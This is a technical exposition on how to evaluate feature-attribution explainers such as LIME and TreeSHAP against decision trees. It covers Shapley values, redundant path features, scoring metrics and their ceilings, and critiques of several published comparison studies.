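Exact Shapley values apply the SHAP formula to the tree. They need the expected output for every subset of known features, and a tree makes this easy to work out. At a split on a known feature, follow the person's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, take both branches and average them, weighting each by its number of training cases. If we know only that Dana's x3 is high, the root split is unknown, so the expected output is 0.55 × 0.909 + 0.45 × 0.563, or 0.753. The full set of values is:

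| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.600 |
| x1 | 0.222 |
| x3 | 0.753 |
| x4 | 0.638 |
| x1, x3 | 0.563 |
| x1, x4 | 0.307 |
| x3, x4 | 0.860 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 0.800 |

The Shapley value of x1 averages what it adds to each subset of the others:

$$\phi_{x1}=\tfrac13(0.222-0.600)+\tfrac16(0.563-0.753)+\tfrac16(0.307-0.638)+\tfrac13(0.800-0.860)\approx-0.233$$

The same sum gives +0.309 for x3 and +0.124 for x4. Summing over every subset becomes impractical with many features. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) developed TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes the same values in time that grows only with the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

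| Reading | x1 | x3 | x4 | Order, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the decision path | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Position on the path | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | x1, x3, x4 |
| Impurity reduction | 0.234 | 0.057 | 0.030 | x1, x3, x4 |
| Path contribution | −0.378 | +0.340 | +0.238 | x1, x3, x4 |
| Exact Shapley value | −0.233 | +0.309 | +0.124 | x3, x1, x4 |

An explainer that names x3 as Dana's most important feature is therefore right under one definition of importance and wrong under three. How much more one feature matters than another also depends on the definition. By impurity reduction, x1 matters about eight times as much as x4, but by path contributions it matters less than twice as much.

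### Why path contributions and Shapley values differ

Path contributions and Shapley values both measure how the output changes as features become known. Path contributions follow the order in which the tree tests the features, while Shapley values average over all orders.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee argue that using a single order is a serious fault, and they illustrate it with two small trees that score a patient's risk. In tree A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Tree B is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so cough matters more in tree B. But tree A tests fever first and tree B tests cough first, which makes the path contribution of cough fall when it should rise. With equal numbers of patients in each leaf, cough contributes 40 in tree A (from 40 to 80) and only 25 in tree B (from 25 to 50) for a patient with both symptoms. The Shapley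 value of cough correctly rises from 30 to 35.

Gain has the same fault. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) measures gain in these trees by the reduction in mean squared error, and the gain from cough falls from 800 to 625.

This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to path contributions. The 2018 paper's other evidence is weaker. The researchers showed tree A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point difference between the average risk of 20 and the patient's risk of 80 among the tree's features. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley answer, but this is evidence that the Shapley explanation is plausible to people, not that it is faithful to the tree.

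### Features on the path that the prediction does not need

Dana is one of the ten borrowers whose path begins with x1 even though their label does not depend on x1. A high x3 and a low x4 are enough for the label "repaid".

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make this idea precise. Let $\kappa$ be the classifier, $v$ the input and $c$ its predicted class. A set of features $X$ is sufficient if

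$$\text{for every input } z:\quad \bigl(z_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in X\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;\kappa(z)=c$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Dana has only one minimal set, x3 and x4. A feature on the path but outside the chosen minimal set is redundant.

One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. In one case, the post is short, it continues an existing thread, and the reader knows the author. The tree's path tests all three facts and ends in "reads". But the tree also predicts "reads" for a short post that starts a new thread, so the length and the author are enough to determine the prediction.

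Some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten detectors goes off. A tree can test only one detector at a time, and a path ends in "alarm" at the first one that has gone off. Whatever the order of the tests, if only the last detector has gone off, the path contains all ten features, although that one is sufficient for the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes such a rule correctly, even the smallest, has a path like this.

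Pruned trees can also have paths that contain redundant features. Across a large collection of public datasets, an average of 32.1% of paths had a redundant feature in trees grown with Interpretable AI at a maximum depth of six. For trees grown with ITI with pruning switched on, the average was 46.9%. Trees from algorithms that search for the best sparse tree also had such paths. In one published tic-tac-toe tree of that kind, a path tests five squares when two would be enough.

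A simple procedure finds the surplus features. It starts with all the features on the path and drops them one at a time, each time checking whether the input could now reach a leaf with a different label. If it could, the procedure restores that feature before trying the next. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, so computing time is no reason to leave redundant features in a reference set.

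Whether they *should* come out is less clear. The tree did test x1 on the way to Dana's label, and a reference set is supposed to record what the model used. The trouble is that another tree can give the same label to every possible borrower without testing x1 on Dana's path:

```
x3?
  low:  x1?
          low  -> "repaid"
          high -> "unpaid"
  high: x4?
          low  -> "repaid"
          high: x1?
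                  low  -> "repaid"
                  high -> "unpaid"
```

Here Dana's path contains only x3 and x4. An explainer that uses only a model's labels cannot distinguish the two trees, so it must give the same explanation for both, apart from random variation. If the reference set is the decision path, at least one of those explanations must lose marks. The minimal set is the same for both trees, so it is the fairer reference for explainers that use only labels.

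### Does a Shapley value for a redundant feature count as an error?

Dana's Shapley values put x1 second, ahead of x4, although her label depends on x4 and not on x1. Three papers from 2023 treat results like this as a refutation of Shapley values. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that misleading rankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

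In Dana's case, the irrelevant feature still outranks a relevant one when her Shapley values explain the label, as her minimal set does, instead of a probability. If we replace the output in each leaf with 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "unpaid", the values become −0.24 for x1, +0.39 for x3 and +0.20 for x4.

The mathematics is correct, but "refutation" seems too strong, because the two methods answer different questions. Only 22% of the borrowers with a high x1 repaid, so learning that Dana has a high x1 lowers the estimate until we also learn x3 and x4. Her Shapley value for x1 reflects that drop, while the minimal set contains the facts that guarantee her label. Someone can use the Shapley values to learn what counted for and against Dana, but should not use them to learn which facts settled the decision.

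A researcher therefore has to decide which question an explanation should answer before testing explainers. A researcher who hasn't decided could leave redundant features such as x1 out of the scoring, so that naming them neither raises nor lowers an explainer's score.

### Features off the path

Changing the tree's label can also require changing a feature that the path never tests. Omar has a low x1, a high x3 and a low x4, so his path contains only x1. Raising x1 alone would put him in Dana's position, and the tree would still label him "repaid". To be labelled "unpaid", he would also need a low x3 or a high x4, and his path tests neither feature.

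Such answers are counterfactual explanations, which Izza and colleagues call contrastive. They explain that the features in these explanations come from paths that lead to other labels, and so may be absent from the path the input followed. Scoring against Omar's decision path would therefore penalize a counterfactual explainer for a correct answer.

So would exact Shapley values. Omar's are 0.191 for x1, 0.088 for x3 and 0.030 for x4. The values for x3 and x4 are above zero because a high x3 and a low x4 are good signs when x1 is unknown. If we count every feature with a nonzero value as named, only one of the three is on his path. Path contributions give the whole 0.309 to x1.

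Omar also has two minimal sufficient sets. One contains only x1, and the other contains x3 and x4, because anyone with Omar's values for both is guaranteed "repaid". Izza and colleagues consider only sets drawn from the path, which leaves x1. A researcher who accepts any minimal set would have to give full marks to two explanations with no feature in common.

### Scoring a list of features

Once we have a reference set, we can score a list by counting. The patient in the earlier diabetes example has three features on the decision path: glucose, body mass index and age. Suppose the data contain eight features, and an explainer ranks them in this order: glucose, age, insulin, body mass index, blood pressure, then the other three. Let $T$ be the reference set and $E$ the features the explainer names. If we count its top five, $E$ contains all three correct features and two wrong ones.

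Recall is the share of the reference set that the explainer found:

$$R=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|T|}=\frac33=1$$

Precision is the share of the named features that are correct:

$$P=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|E|}=\frac35=0.6$$

F1 combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times0.6\times1}{1.6}=0.75$$

F0.5 does the same but gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}=\frac{1.25\times0.6\times1}{1.15}\approx0.65$$

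F0.5 suits cases where a false reason does more harm than a missing one. This may well be true for a rejected applicant who spends a year improving the wrong thing.

### Choosing how many features to count

The number five in that example was arbitrary. The explainer ranked all eight features, and somebody had to decide where the explanation ended. The same ranking gives very different scores for different cutoffs:

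| Features counted | Recall | Precision | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The best cutoff is four by F1 and two by F0.5. Recall never falls as the list gets longer, and it reaches 1 for any explainer that lists every feature. Velmurugan and colleagues noticed that LINDA-BN, an explainer that fits a Bayesian network around the input, often had high recall simply because it returned so many features.

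One solution is to count as many features from the explanation as the reference set contains. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, as in the row for three features, and nobody has to choose how many features to count. But this gives the explainer the length of the right answer, which nobody would know for an opaque model.

Velmurugan and colleagues instead used a threshold, and counted a feature as important if its score, ignoring the sign, was within the top 5% of the range between the lowest and highest scores. They had tried ten thresholds from 5% to 50% on 126 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. The threshold made no difference in 38 of these, and 5% gave the best F1 in 49 of the other 88. They therefore chose the cutoff using the same kind of score that they then reported, which probably inflates the explainers' scores a little.

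Such a strict threshold also limits what we can learn from the scores. Dana's highest Shapley value is 0.309 and her lowest is 0, for the unused x2, so a feature needs at least 0.294 to count, and only x3 passes. With path contributions, only x1 passes. Both lists have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 against her decision path, although they contain different features. We should expect high precision and low recall from this threshold whenever one feature stands out and the path is long.

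Another option is the area under the curve (AUC), which uses the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen feature from the reference set ranks above a randomly chosen feature outside it. The diabetes example has 15 such pairs, and only insulin and body mass index are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. Random rankings would average 0.5.

### What guessing would score

A recall of 1 with five features sounds impressive until we ask what a guess would achieve. Suppose someone draws $K$ features at random from $d$. Each feature in the reference set has a probability of $K/d$ of being among them, so on average the draw contains $|T|K/d$ correct features. Dividing by $|T|$ gives

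$$\text{expected recall}=\frac{K}{d}=\frac58=0.625$$

A random list of five features out of eight therefore recovers 62.5% of the reference set on average, whatever the size of that set. It contains all three features on the patient's path about 18% of the time. The expected precision of a random list is $|T|/d$, here 3/8, at any cutoff.

Anyone who reports recall should report $K/d$ next to it. If the number of features varies from one input to another, as the number of words does in product reviews, they should calculate $K/d$ for each input and average the results. It can also help to rescale recall so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect list scores 1:

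$$\frac{R-K/d}{1-K/d}$$

With five features out of eight, a recall of 0.75 becomes 1/3. With five out of 100, the same recall becomes 0.74.

The value of $d$ depends on how the researcher prepares the data. Velmurugan and colleagues turned each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, a standard step that left their Adult Income dataset with 104 columns. Splitting marital status into columns for married, divorced and so on lowers the chance level without making the prediction harder to explain.

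### Scoring an order

When the reference is a ranking, the score has to compare two orders. Kendall's tau-b looks at every pair of features. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Out of $N$ pairs, let $N_1$ be tied in one ranking and $N_2$ in the other. Then

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-N_1)(N-N_2)}}$$

A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no association. Dana's path contributions give the order x1, x3, x4, and her Shapley values give x3, x1, x4. Two of the three feature pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau_b=(2-1)/3\approx0.33$.

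Ties in the tree's ranking can sharply limit an explainer's tau-b. A decision path gives no order to the features it does not test, so it is natural to tie them all for last place. In the diabetes example, this ties ten of the 28 pairs. If the explainer gives all eight features different scores, however small, even a perfect ordering of the three tested features reaches only $18/\sqrt{18\times28}$, or 0.80. With three features on the path and 104 in the data, the maximum is 0.24. A low tau-b on a dataset with many features may therefore show very little about the explainer, and researchers should report the highest value it could have reached.

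Rank-biased overlap concentrates on the top of the two lists. At each depth $k$, let $A_k$ be the share of features that the two top-$k$ lists have in common. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{\,k-1}A_k$$

The researcher chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few places. For short lists, researchers usually assume that the last observed agreement continues at greater depths. Dana's two orders have nothing in common at depth one and agree fully from depth two onwards, so with $p=0.5$ the score is $0.5\times0+0.5\times1=0.5$.

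With $p=0.9$, the same two orders score 0.9, and even a complete reversal of three features scores about 0.86, because both lists contain the same features by depth three. Rank-biased overlap works well for long lists in which only the top matters, but for a reference tree with a handful of features, a large $p$ gives almost any explanation a high score.

### When the reference suits the explainer

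The definition of importance may determine which explanation method scores best. If the reference consists of exact Shapley values, TreeSHAP gets a perfect score on every tree because the test compares a calculation with itself. The Saabas method likewise gets a perfect score if the reference consists of path contributions.

TreeSHAP has an advantage even when the reference is just the decision path, because it reads the tree's splits and case counts directly and always gives zero to a feature the tree never uses. An explainer that only listed the features in the borrower tree would recover Dana's whole path, so access to the tree provides much of the answer before TreeSHAP calculates anything. Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that TreeSHAP's precision is very high on their trees also because a feature's position in the tree affects both the prediction and the SHAP calculation.

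TreeSHAP reads a tree's splits, so it cannot run on a neural network, which has none. A high score for "SHAP" on a tree may therefore come from a program quite different from the one that would explain the opaque model. To learn how SHAP performs on opaque models, a researcher should test a version that uses only the tree's outputs.

A reference can also put an explainer at a disadvantage. For linear models, Velmurugan and colleagues ranked features by the size of their coefficients. This suits LIME, whose explanation is itself a set of coefficients. SHAP for linear models multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large its coefficient. SHAP then scores lower because it measures a different quantity from the reference.

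The definition of importance can change which explainer scores higher, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* compared two explainers for search rankings, LIRME and EXS, against two references. One measured a feature's importance by changes in the tree's output, and the other by how often the feature appears on the decision path. The researchers expected the output-based reference to favour LIRME, which explains the model's score directly, and the frequency-based reference to favour EXS. The opposite happened in their worked example. EXS had the higher rank correlation with the output-based reference (0.49 against 0.40), and LIRME had the higher one with the frequency-based reference (0.39 against 0.30). The model, the input and the two explanations were the same in both comparisons. However, the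 example covered a single search result, so it is weak evidence about either explainer in general.

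## How well do explainers recover the features of a tree presented as a black box?

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a decision tree to predict diabetes, and LIME recovered 99.8% of the features on its decision paths. When the same four researchers repeated the test on the same dataset in 2023, LIME recovered 30%. The figure fell because they had changed how many features they counted from each explanation. The second tree was as accurate as the first and was trained on the same number of patients.

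Direct tests of explainers have several gaps of this kind, so their main results can't support conclusions about LIME or SHAP without closer analysis.

### Removing one word at a time

The 2016 test by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME recovered over 90% of the features, also included three rival methods. Each, like LIME, could select up to ten words from a review. The first picked words at random. The second, Parzen, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and selected the words to which that approximation was most sensitive. The third, a greedy method, repeatedly deleted the word that contributed most to the predicted class until the prediction changed or it had deleted ten words.

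The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on trees, because changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's output. Suppose a tree labels a review "favourable" if it contains "superb", and otherwise checks for "excellent", which also leads to "favourable". If a review contains both words, deleting "superb" does not change the label, because the tree then checks for "excellent". Deleting "excellent" does not change it either, so the greedy method has no basis for selecting "superb", the only word the tree checked in the original review.

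LIME avoids this problem because it deletes several words at random from each altered copy (15,000 copies in this experiment). Some copies lack both words, and the label changes in those. But the tree's output depends on the two words in exactly the same way, so LIME can't distinguish them and would name "excellent" as well. That is a mistake by the standard of the decision path, though Ribeiro and colleagues measured only recall, which does not count such mistakes.

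The test showed how badly the greedy method handles features that can stand in for one another. Trying the method only on logistic regression would not have revealed this.

### The same six datasets in 2021 and 2023

Velmurugan and colleagues (2021) compared LIME with TreeSHAP on six public datasets, using one tree for each dataset. The reference set was the distinct features on the decision path. To measure recall, they took the explainer's top k features, where k was the number of splits on the tree's longest path. If this exceeded the number of features in the data, they set k to two-thirds of the number of features.

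The 2023 study by Velmurugan and colleagues covered 14 datasets and added two more explainers. It kept the decision path as the reference set, but counted only features whose scores fell in the top 5% of the range. Six datasets appear in both studies:

| Dataset | Features counted in 2021 | Recall from guessing, 2021 | LIME, 2021 | SHAP, 2021 | LIME, 2023 | SHAP, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
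| Diabetes | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Breast Cancer | 5 of 30 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Adult Income | 17 of 104 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Housing | about 9 of 13 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Bike rentals | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Student scores | 28 of 58 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The numbers of features counted follow from the 2021 rule and the published tree depths. The guessing column is the number of features counted divided by the number of features available.

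The 2023 precision scores show that recall was low because the explainers named too few features. On Adult Income, SHAP had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.19, so every feature it named was on the decision path, but it named only about one in five of the features there. On Diabetes, LIME had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.30, which suggests that it typically named one feature on a path with about three. This limits recall to a third, as with Dana's path.

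In 2023 the researchers also rescaled numerical features to run from 0 to 1 and averaged five explanations for each prediction instead of ten. Neither change can account for much of the drop. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the tree can still make the same splits. Averaging steadies LIME, whose results vary from run to run, but has no effect on TreeSHAP, which gives the same values every time and whose recall fell just as far.

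Housing and bike rentals are harder to compare because the 2023 study split their categorical features into separate columns, which took Housing from 13 columns to 23 and bike rentals from 12 to 62. The other four datasets kept the same number of columns, and all six kept the same number of training cases.

The 2021 recall figures came from the long list of features, but the precision figures came from a much shorter list containing only features with scores in the top quartile. So no single list achieved both SHAP's recall of 0.94 and its precision of 0.97 on Diabetes. Velmurugan and colleagues acknowledge that using two lists rules out an F1 score.

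### How much better than guessing

LIME's recall of 0.998 on Diabetes is impressive even though a random list of five of the eight features would average 0.625. When recall is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect list scores 1, LIME still gets 0.995. The same adjustment lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.41 on bike rentals, but only from 0.76 to 0.71 on Adult Income. LIME therefore does much better on Adult Income than on bike rentals, even though its unadjusted recall is slightly lower there.

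One of the paper's main conclusions is that LIME's recall was lowest on datasets with many features. Velmurugan and colleagues suggested that its explanations become unstable there. But the adjusted scores don't fall steadily as features are added. In order from the dataset with 8 features to the one with 104, they are 0.995, 0.41, 0.65, 0.83, 0.62 and 0.71. The 2023 study also found no relationship between the number of features and LIME's correctness. It suggests that averaging several explanations may have hidden the instability, but the 2021 study had averaged even more of them.

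The low adjusted score for bike rentals may be misleading, because the counting rule can make a perfect score impossible. The researchers counted eight features, which can recover at most 0.80 of the features on a path that tests ten. LIME and SHAP scored 0.80 and 0.82, so both may have been close to the maximum.

The figure for student scores is uncertain for a different reason. According to the 2021 paper, that tree had 3,516 leaves, but it was trained on only 454 cases, and each leaf needs at least one. The paper gives 25 leaves for the bike rentals tree, which was trained on 12,165 cases, so the two rows may have been swapped. If so, the researchers counted 19 features for student scores, guessing would recover 0.33, and LIME's adjusted score would be 0.71 instead of 0.62.

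Choosing at random from all the features is too easy a baseline for TreeSHAP, which has access to the tree's splits and therefore to the features it uses. The Breast Cancer tree has six splits, so it uses at most six of the 30 features. If it used five or fewer, TreeSHAP's top five would include them all, because unused features get an attribution of zero, and its recall would be 1. Its recall was 0.85, so the tree must use six. Choosing five of those six at random would give an average recall of 5/6, or 0.83.

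On that tree, TreeSHAP was barely better than guessing at identifying which of the tree's features were on a particular patient's path. LIME also scored 0.85, a much more impressive result because LIME, unlike TreeSHAP, worked without access to the tree's structure.

### Four explainers on 14 trees

The 2023 study by Velmurugan and colleagues gives separate results for every tree. Averaged over the trees, they are:

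| Explainer | Trees | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 14 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 14 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| ACV | 14 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| LINDA-BN | 7 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The precision of LIME and TreeSHAP is the most useful result here. When either gave a feature one of its highest scores, the feature was nearly always on the decision path. The clearest exception was LIME on the Mushroom data, where its precision was 0.47. This is slightly at odds with the paper's finding that LIME is more accurate on datasets with a larger share of categorical features, since every feature in the Mushroom data is categorical.

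LINDA-BN has a high average recall because it lists many features. On the Nursery data, which has 27 columns, its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.04. Since 1/27 is 0.037, it appears to have named every column when the path contained only one. Velmurugan and colleagues note that they had to convert LINDA-BN's output into importance scores themselves, and that its designers meant it to show how features depend on one another.

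Unlike the other three, ACV (Active Coalition of Variables) fits a random forest to the model's outputs across the training data, then looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. Although the researchers tuned the forest until its predictions closely matched the trees', ACV recovered only a quarter of the path features on average.

However, ACV scored low partly because it was compared with the decision path, which a sufficient set need not match, as Omar's case showed. ACV also returned nothing when no set reached the required probability, and the researchers scored those cases as failures.

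### Rank correlations with a low ceiling

Velmurugan and colleagues conclude that none of the four explainers fully captured the features' order of importance, but the evidence about LIME is weaker than it appears.

On the Nursery tree, LIME had perfect precision and recall but a rank correlation of only 0.27. Precision and recall can both be perfect under the 5% rule if each path tests a single feature and LIME always ranks it first. The other 26 features then tie for last place in the reference, but not in LIME's scores. Only 26 of the 351 feature pairs are ordered in the reference, so the highest possible tau-b is $\sqrt{26/351}$, or 0.27. LIME's rank correlation therefore seems to be as high as it could be.

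The Iris tree shows the same thing. The data have four features, and with one on each path, three of the six feature pairs have an order. The ceiling is therefore $\sqrt{3/6}$, or 0.71, which is what LIME scored. TreeSHAP scored 1.00 on both trees because it gives exactly zero to every unused feature and so reproduces the ties. Both explainers put the right feature first every time on the Nursery tree, even though TreeSHAP's score there is almost four times LIME's.

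Larger trees leave more room for real differences, but the highest possible score is still low. On Adult Income, a path with six of the 104 features would limit LIME's score to about 0.34, and LIME scored 0.24.

A similar problem affects *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, which tested LIRME and EXS on a tree that scores search results. The researchers chose their tree by cross-validation, from random combinations of limits on depth and group size. The winning tree had a depth of four. They explained its output for 1,963 search results, each described by 49 features:

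| Model | Measure | LIRME | EXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AUC | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree | Spearman correlation | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| LambdaMART | AUC | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| LambdaMART | Spearman correlation | 0.12 | 0.12 |

These figures use the reference based on changes in the tree's output. The reference based on frequency gives similar results. LambdaMART is an ensemble, and the one used here has three trees with a depth of 20. The Spearman correlation, like tau-b, compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

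A path in this tree can test at most four features, so at least 45 of the 49 features tie for last place. An explainer that gives every feature a different score therefore can't reach a Spearman correlation much above 0.5, even if it ranks the features on the path perfectly. Given that limit, the correlation of 0.3 is mediocre, but not negligible as the paper claims.

The AUC also has a ceiling. The researchers calculated it by treating the top five features in the reference as important. Every path tests fewer than five features, so at least one "important" feature was probably one that the tree had not tested, depending on how they broke the ties. An explainer can't be expected to match an arbitrary choice among untested features. This may partly explain why the AUC was high when they counted only the top feature and fell as they counted more.

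The paper also concludes that EXS is better for the decision tree and LIRME for LambdaMART. Its results only partly support this. EXS had the higher AUC on both models, and LIRME led on LambdaMART only in Spearman correlation and Euclidean similarity. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between individual search results, where the AUC had a standard deviation of around 0.09.

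### Leaving out the bad explanations

A test's result also depends on which explanations the researcher scores. In 2023, Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane compared their own explainer, BARBE, with LIME and Anchor in *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE*. Like LIME, BARBE makes altered copies of an input and gets the model's label for each. It then learns if-then rules from the copies instead of a linear model, and ranks each feature by the number of copies covered by rules that mention it. Anchor, a later method by the inventors of LIME, looks for a single if-then rule that keeps the prediction the same about 95% of the time.

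The models were decision trees with a maximum depth of five, trained on 11 public datasets. Each explainer made 5,000 altered copies per input, and the researchers averaged over five runs:

| Explainer | Average F0.5 | Datasets won | Average rank-biased overlap | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBE | 0.662 | 8 | 0.455 | 6 |
| LIME | 0.559 | 1 | 0.476 | 1 |
| Anchor | 0.515 | 2 | 0.406 | 4 |

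BARBE has a clear lead in F0.5, but it lost on three datasets, to LIME on Poker and to Anchor on Magic and Hepatitis. The text of the paper slightly overstates the lead by saying that BARBE was best on all but two.

The ranking scores are more confusing. The text puts BARBE first and Anchor second at ordering the features, which is correct by number of datasets won. By average score, LIME comes first and Anchor last. LIME's lead comes from one dataset, Hungarian, where it scored 0.776 against BARBE's 0.427. Without that dataset, BARBE would be narrowly ahead, so the scores don't clearly show that either LIME or BARBE is better at ordering features.

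A more serious problem is that Motallebi and colleagues did not grade the three explainers on the same cases. They scored LIME and BARBE only where the explainer had reproduced the tree's label. For LIME, they dropped an explanation if its linear model gave the predicted class a score below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of classes. Anchor has no internal model to check, so they kept all its explanations, including any bad ones. This makes Anchor look worse compared with the other two. LIME's and BARBE's scores also leave out the obvious failures, so they overstate the quality of the explanations a user would get in practice.

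The filter is reasonable, because a user could apply the same check to an opaque model. But the share of each explainer's explanations that the filter removes is part of that explainer's performance, so a fair comparison would report this share or use only the cases on which all three explainers passed.

BARBE's designers also tried several ways of ranking features and kept the one that best matched the features the model used. They don't describe a similar search for LIME or Anchor. If they chose the ranking method on the same 11 datasets, BARBE's scores are somewhat too high.

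The comparison also depends on the choice of F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. LIME usually had higher recall than BARBE but lower precision, so F0.5 favours BARBE. The researchers defend the choice by arguing that a short list of correct features is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model. That seems right, but a user who needs to know everything that counted against them would put recall first.

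### Settings inside the explainer

LIME is a family of procedures, and a direct test evaluates only one of them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) show this with a single prediction in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. Their tree has a maximum depth of five and uses ten measurements of a page from a medieval bible to identify which of 12 copyists wrote it. The tree is right only 60% of the time and was wrong about the page they chose, but this doesn't affect the test because the explanation only has to describe what the tree did.

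The tree attributed the page to copyist 7 after testing four features: the distance between columns, the number of rows, the number of peaks, and a measure called exploitation. Another path to copyist 7 uses the upper and lower margins. The researchers ran LIME on the original measurements, on the measurements sorted into bins by one of LIME's options, and on a damaged version in which they had overwritten three random features with −10, an impossible value.

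With the original measurements, LIME ranked the six features from the two paths highest and correctly showed which counted for copyist 7 and which against. With the damaged version, it got several of these directions wrong. One of the overwritten features was the distance between columns, which both paths test. LIME's results on the binned version were closer to the tree's rules than those on the damaged version.

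Counting how many of the right features LIME names would not have revealed the damage. Three of its top four features are on the page's decision path with either the original or the damaged measurements, compared with two with the binned measurements. The damaged explanation therefore ties for first place on recall or precision at four features. Most direct tests ignore the sign of a feature's score, so they can't detect when an explainer names the right features but reverses their directions.

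LIME's own measure of quality, $R^2$, was no better. It is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model accounts for. It was 0.13 with the original measurements, 0.09 with the binned ones and 0.39 with the damaged ones, so the worst explanation had by far the highest $R^2$. One page is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a high $R^2$ does not guarantee a good explanation.

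*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested binning more systematically, with 120 inputs per comparison. Sorting each feature into three equal-width bins shifted about 5% of SHAP's total importance between features, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. The top features kept their positions. LIME's $R^2$ hardly changed between versions of the data that produced different explanations, which agrees with the example of the copyists.

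This may explain why short lists of features do better than long ones in direct tests. The first one or two features stay the same under most changes in settings, while lower-ranked features depend on choices that people don't usually consider part of the explanation.

The number of altered copies, or samples, is another such choice. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses only a model's outputs, to a transparent model whose exact importance scores were known. KernelSHAP's rank correlation with those scores rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500, while LIME's levelled off at about 0.63. Testing both at a single setting would not have shown whether an explainer needed more samples or was measuring something else.

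### An exact answer that fails the test

Even an explainer that makes no errors of calculation can fail. Here is a made-up tree with two yes-or-no features, whose output is a number:

```
x1?
  yes -> 1
  no:  x2?
         yes -> 0
         no  -> 4
```

Suppose all four combinations of features are equally common, and we want to explain the output of 1 for a case where x1 and x2 are both yes. The decision path contains only x1, and the value of x1 alone guarantees the output.

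The average output is $(1+1+0+4)/4=1.5$. If we know only x1, the expected output is 1, and if we know only x2, it is 0.5. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{x1}=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0$$

$$\phi_{x2}=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

The only feature on the path gets zero credit, and the feature that the tree did not test gets all of it. If TreeSHAP's explanation were limited to one feature, its recall and precision would both be 0, even though it had computed the SHAP values exactly as defined.

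*The Explanation Game* (2025) describes a general way to construct such cases by choosing leaf values that make the scores of the features that matter cancel out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples for both classifiers and regression models.

If the numbers 0, 1 and 4 are just names for three classes, we don't need to average them. We can instead explain the probability of class 1, which is 1 when x1 is yes and 0 otherwise. Then x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0, as they should. But if the output is an amount, such as days in hospital, it makes sense to average it, and the odd scores remain.

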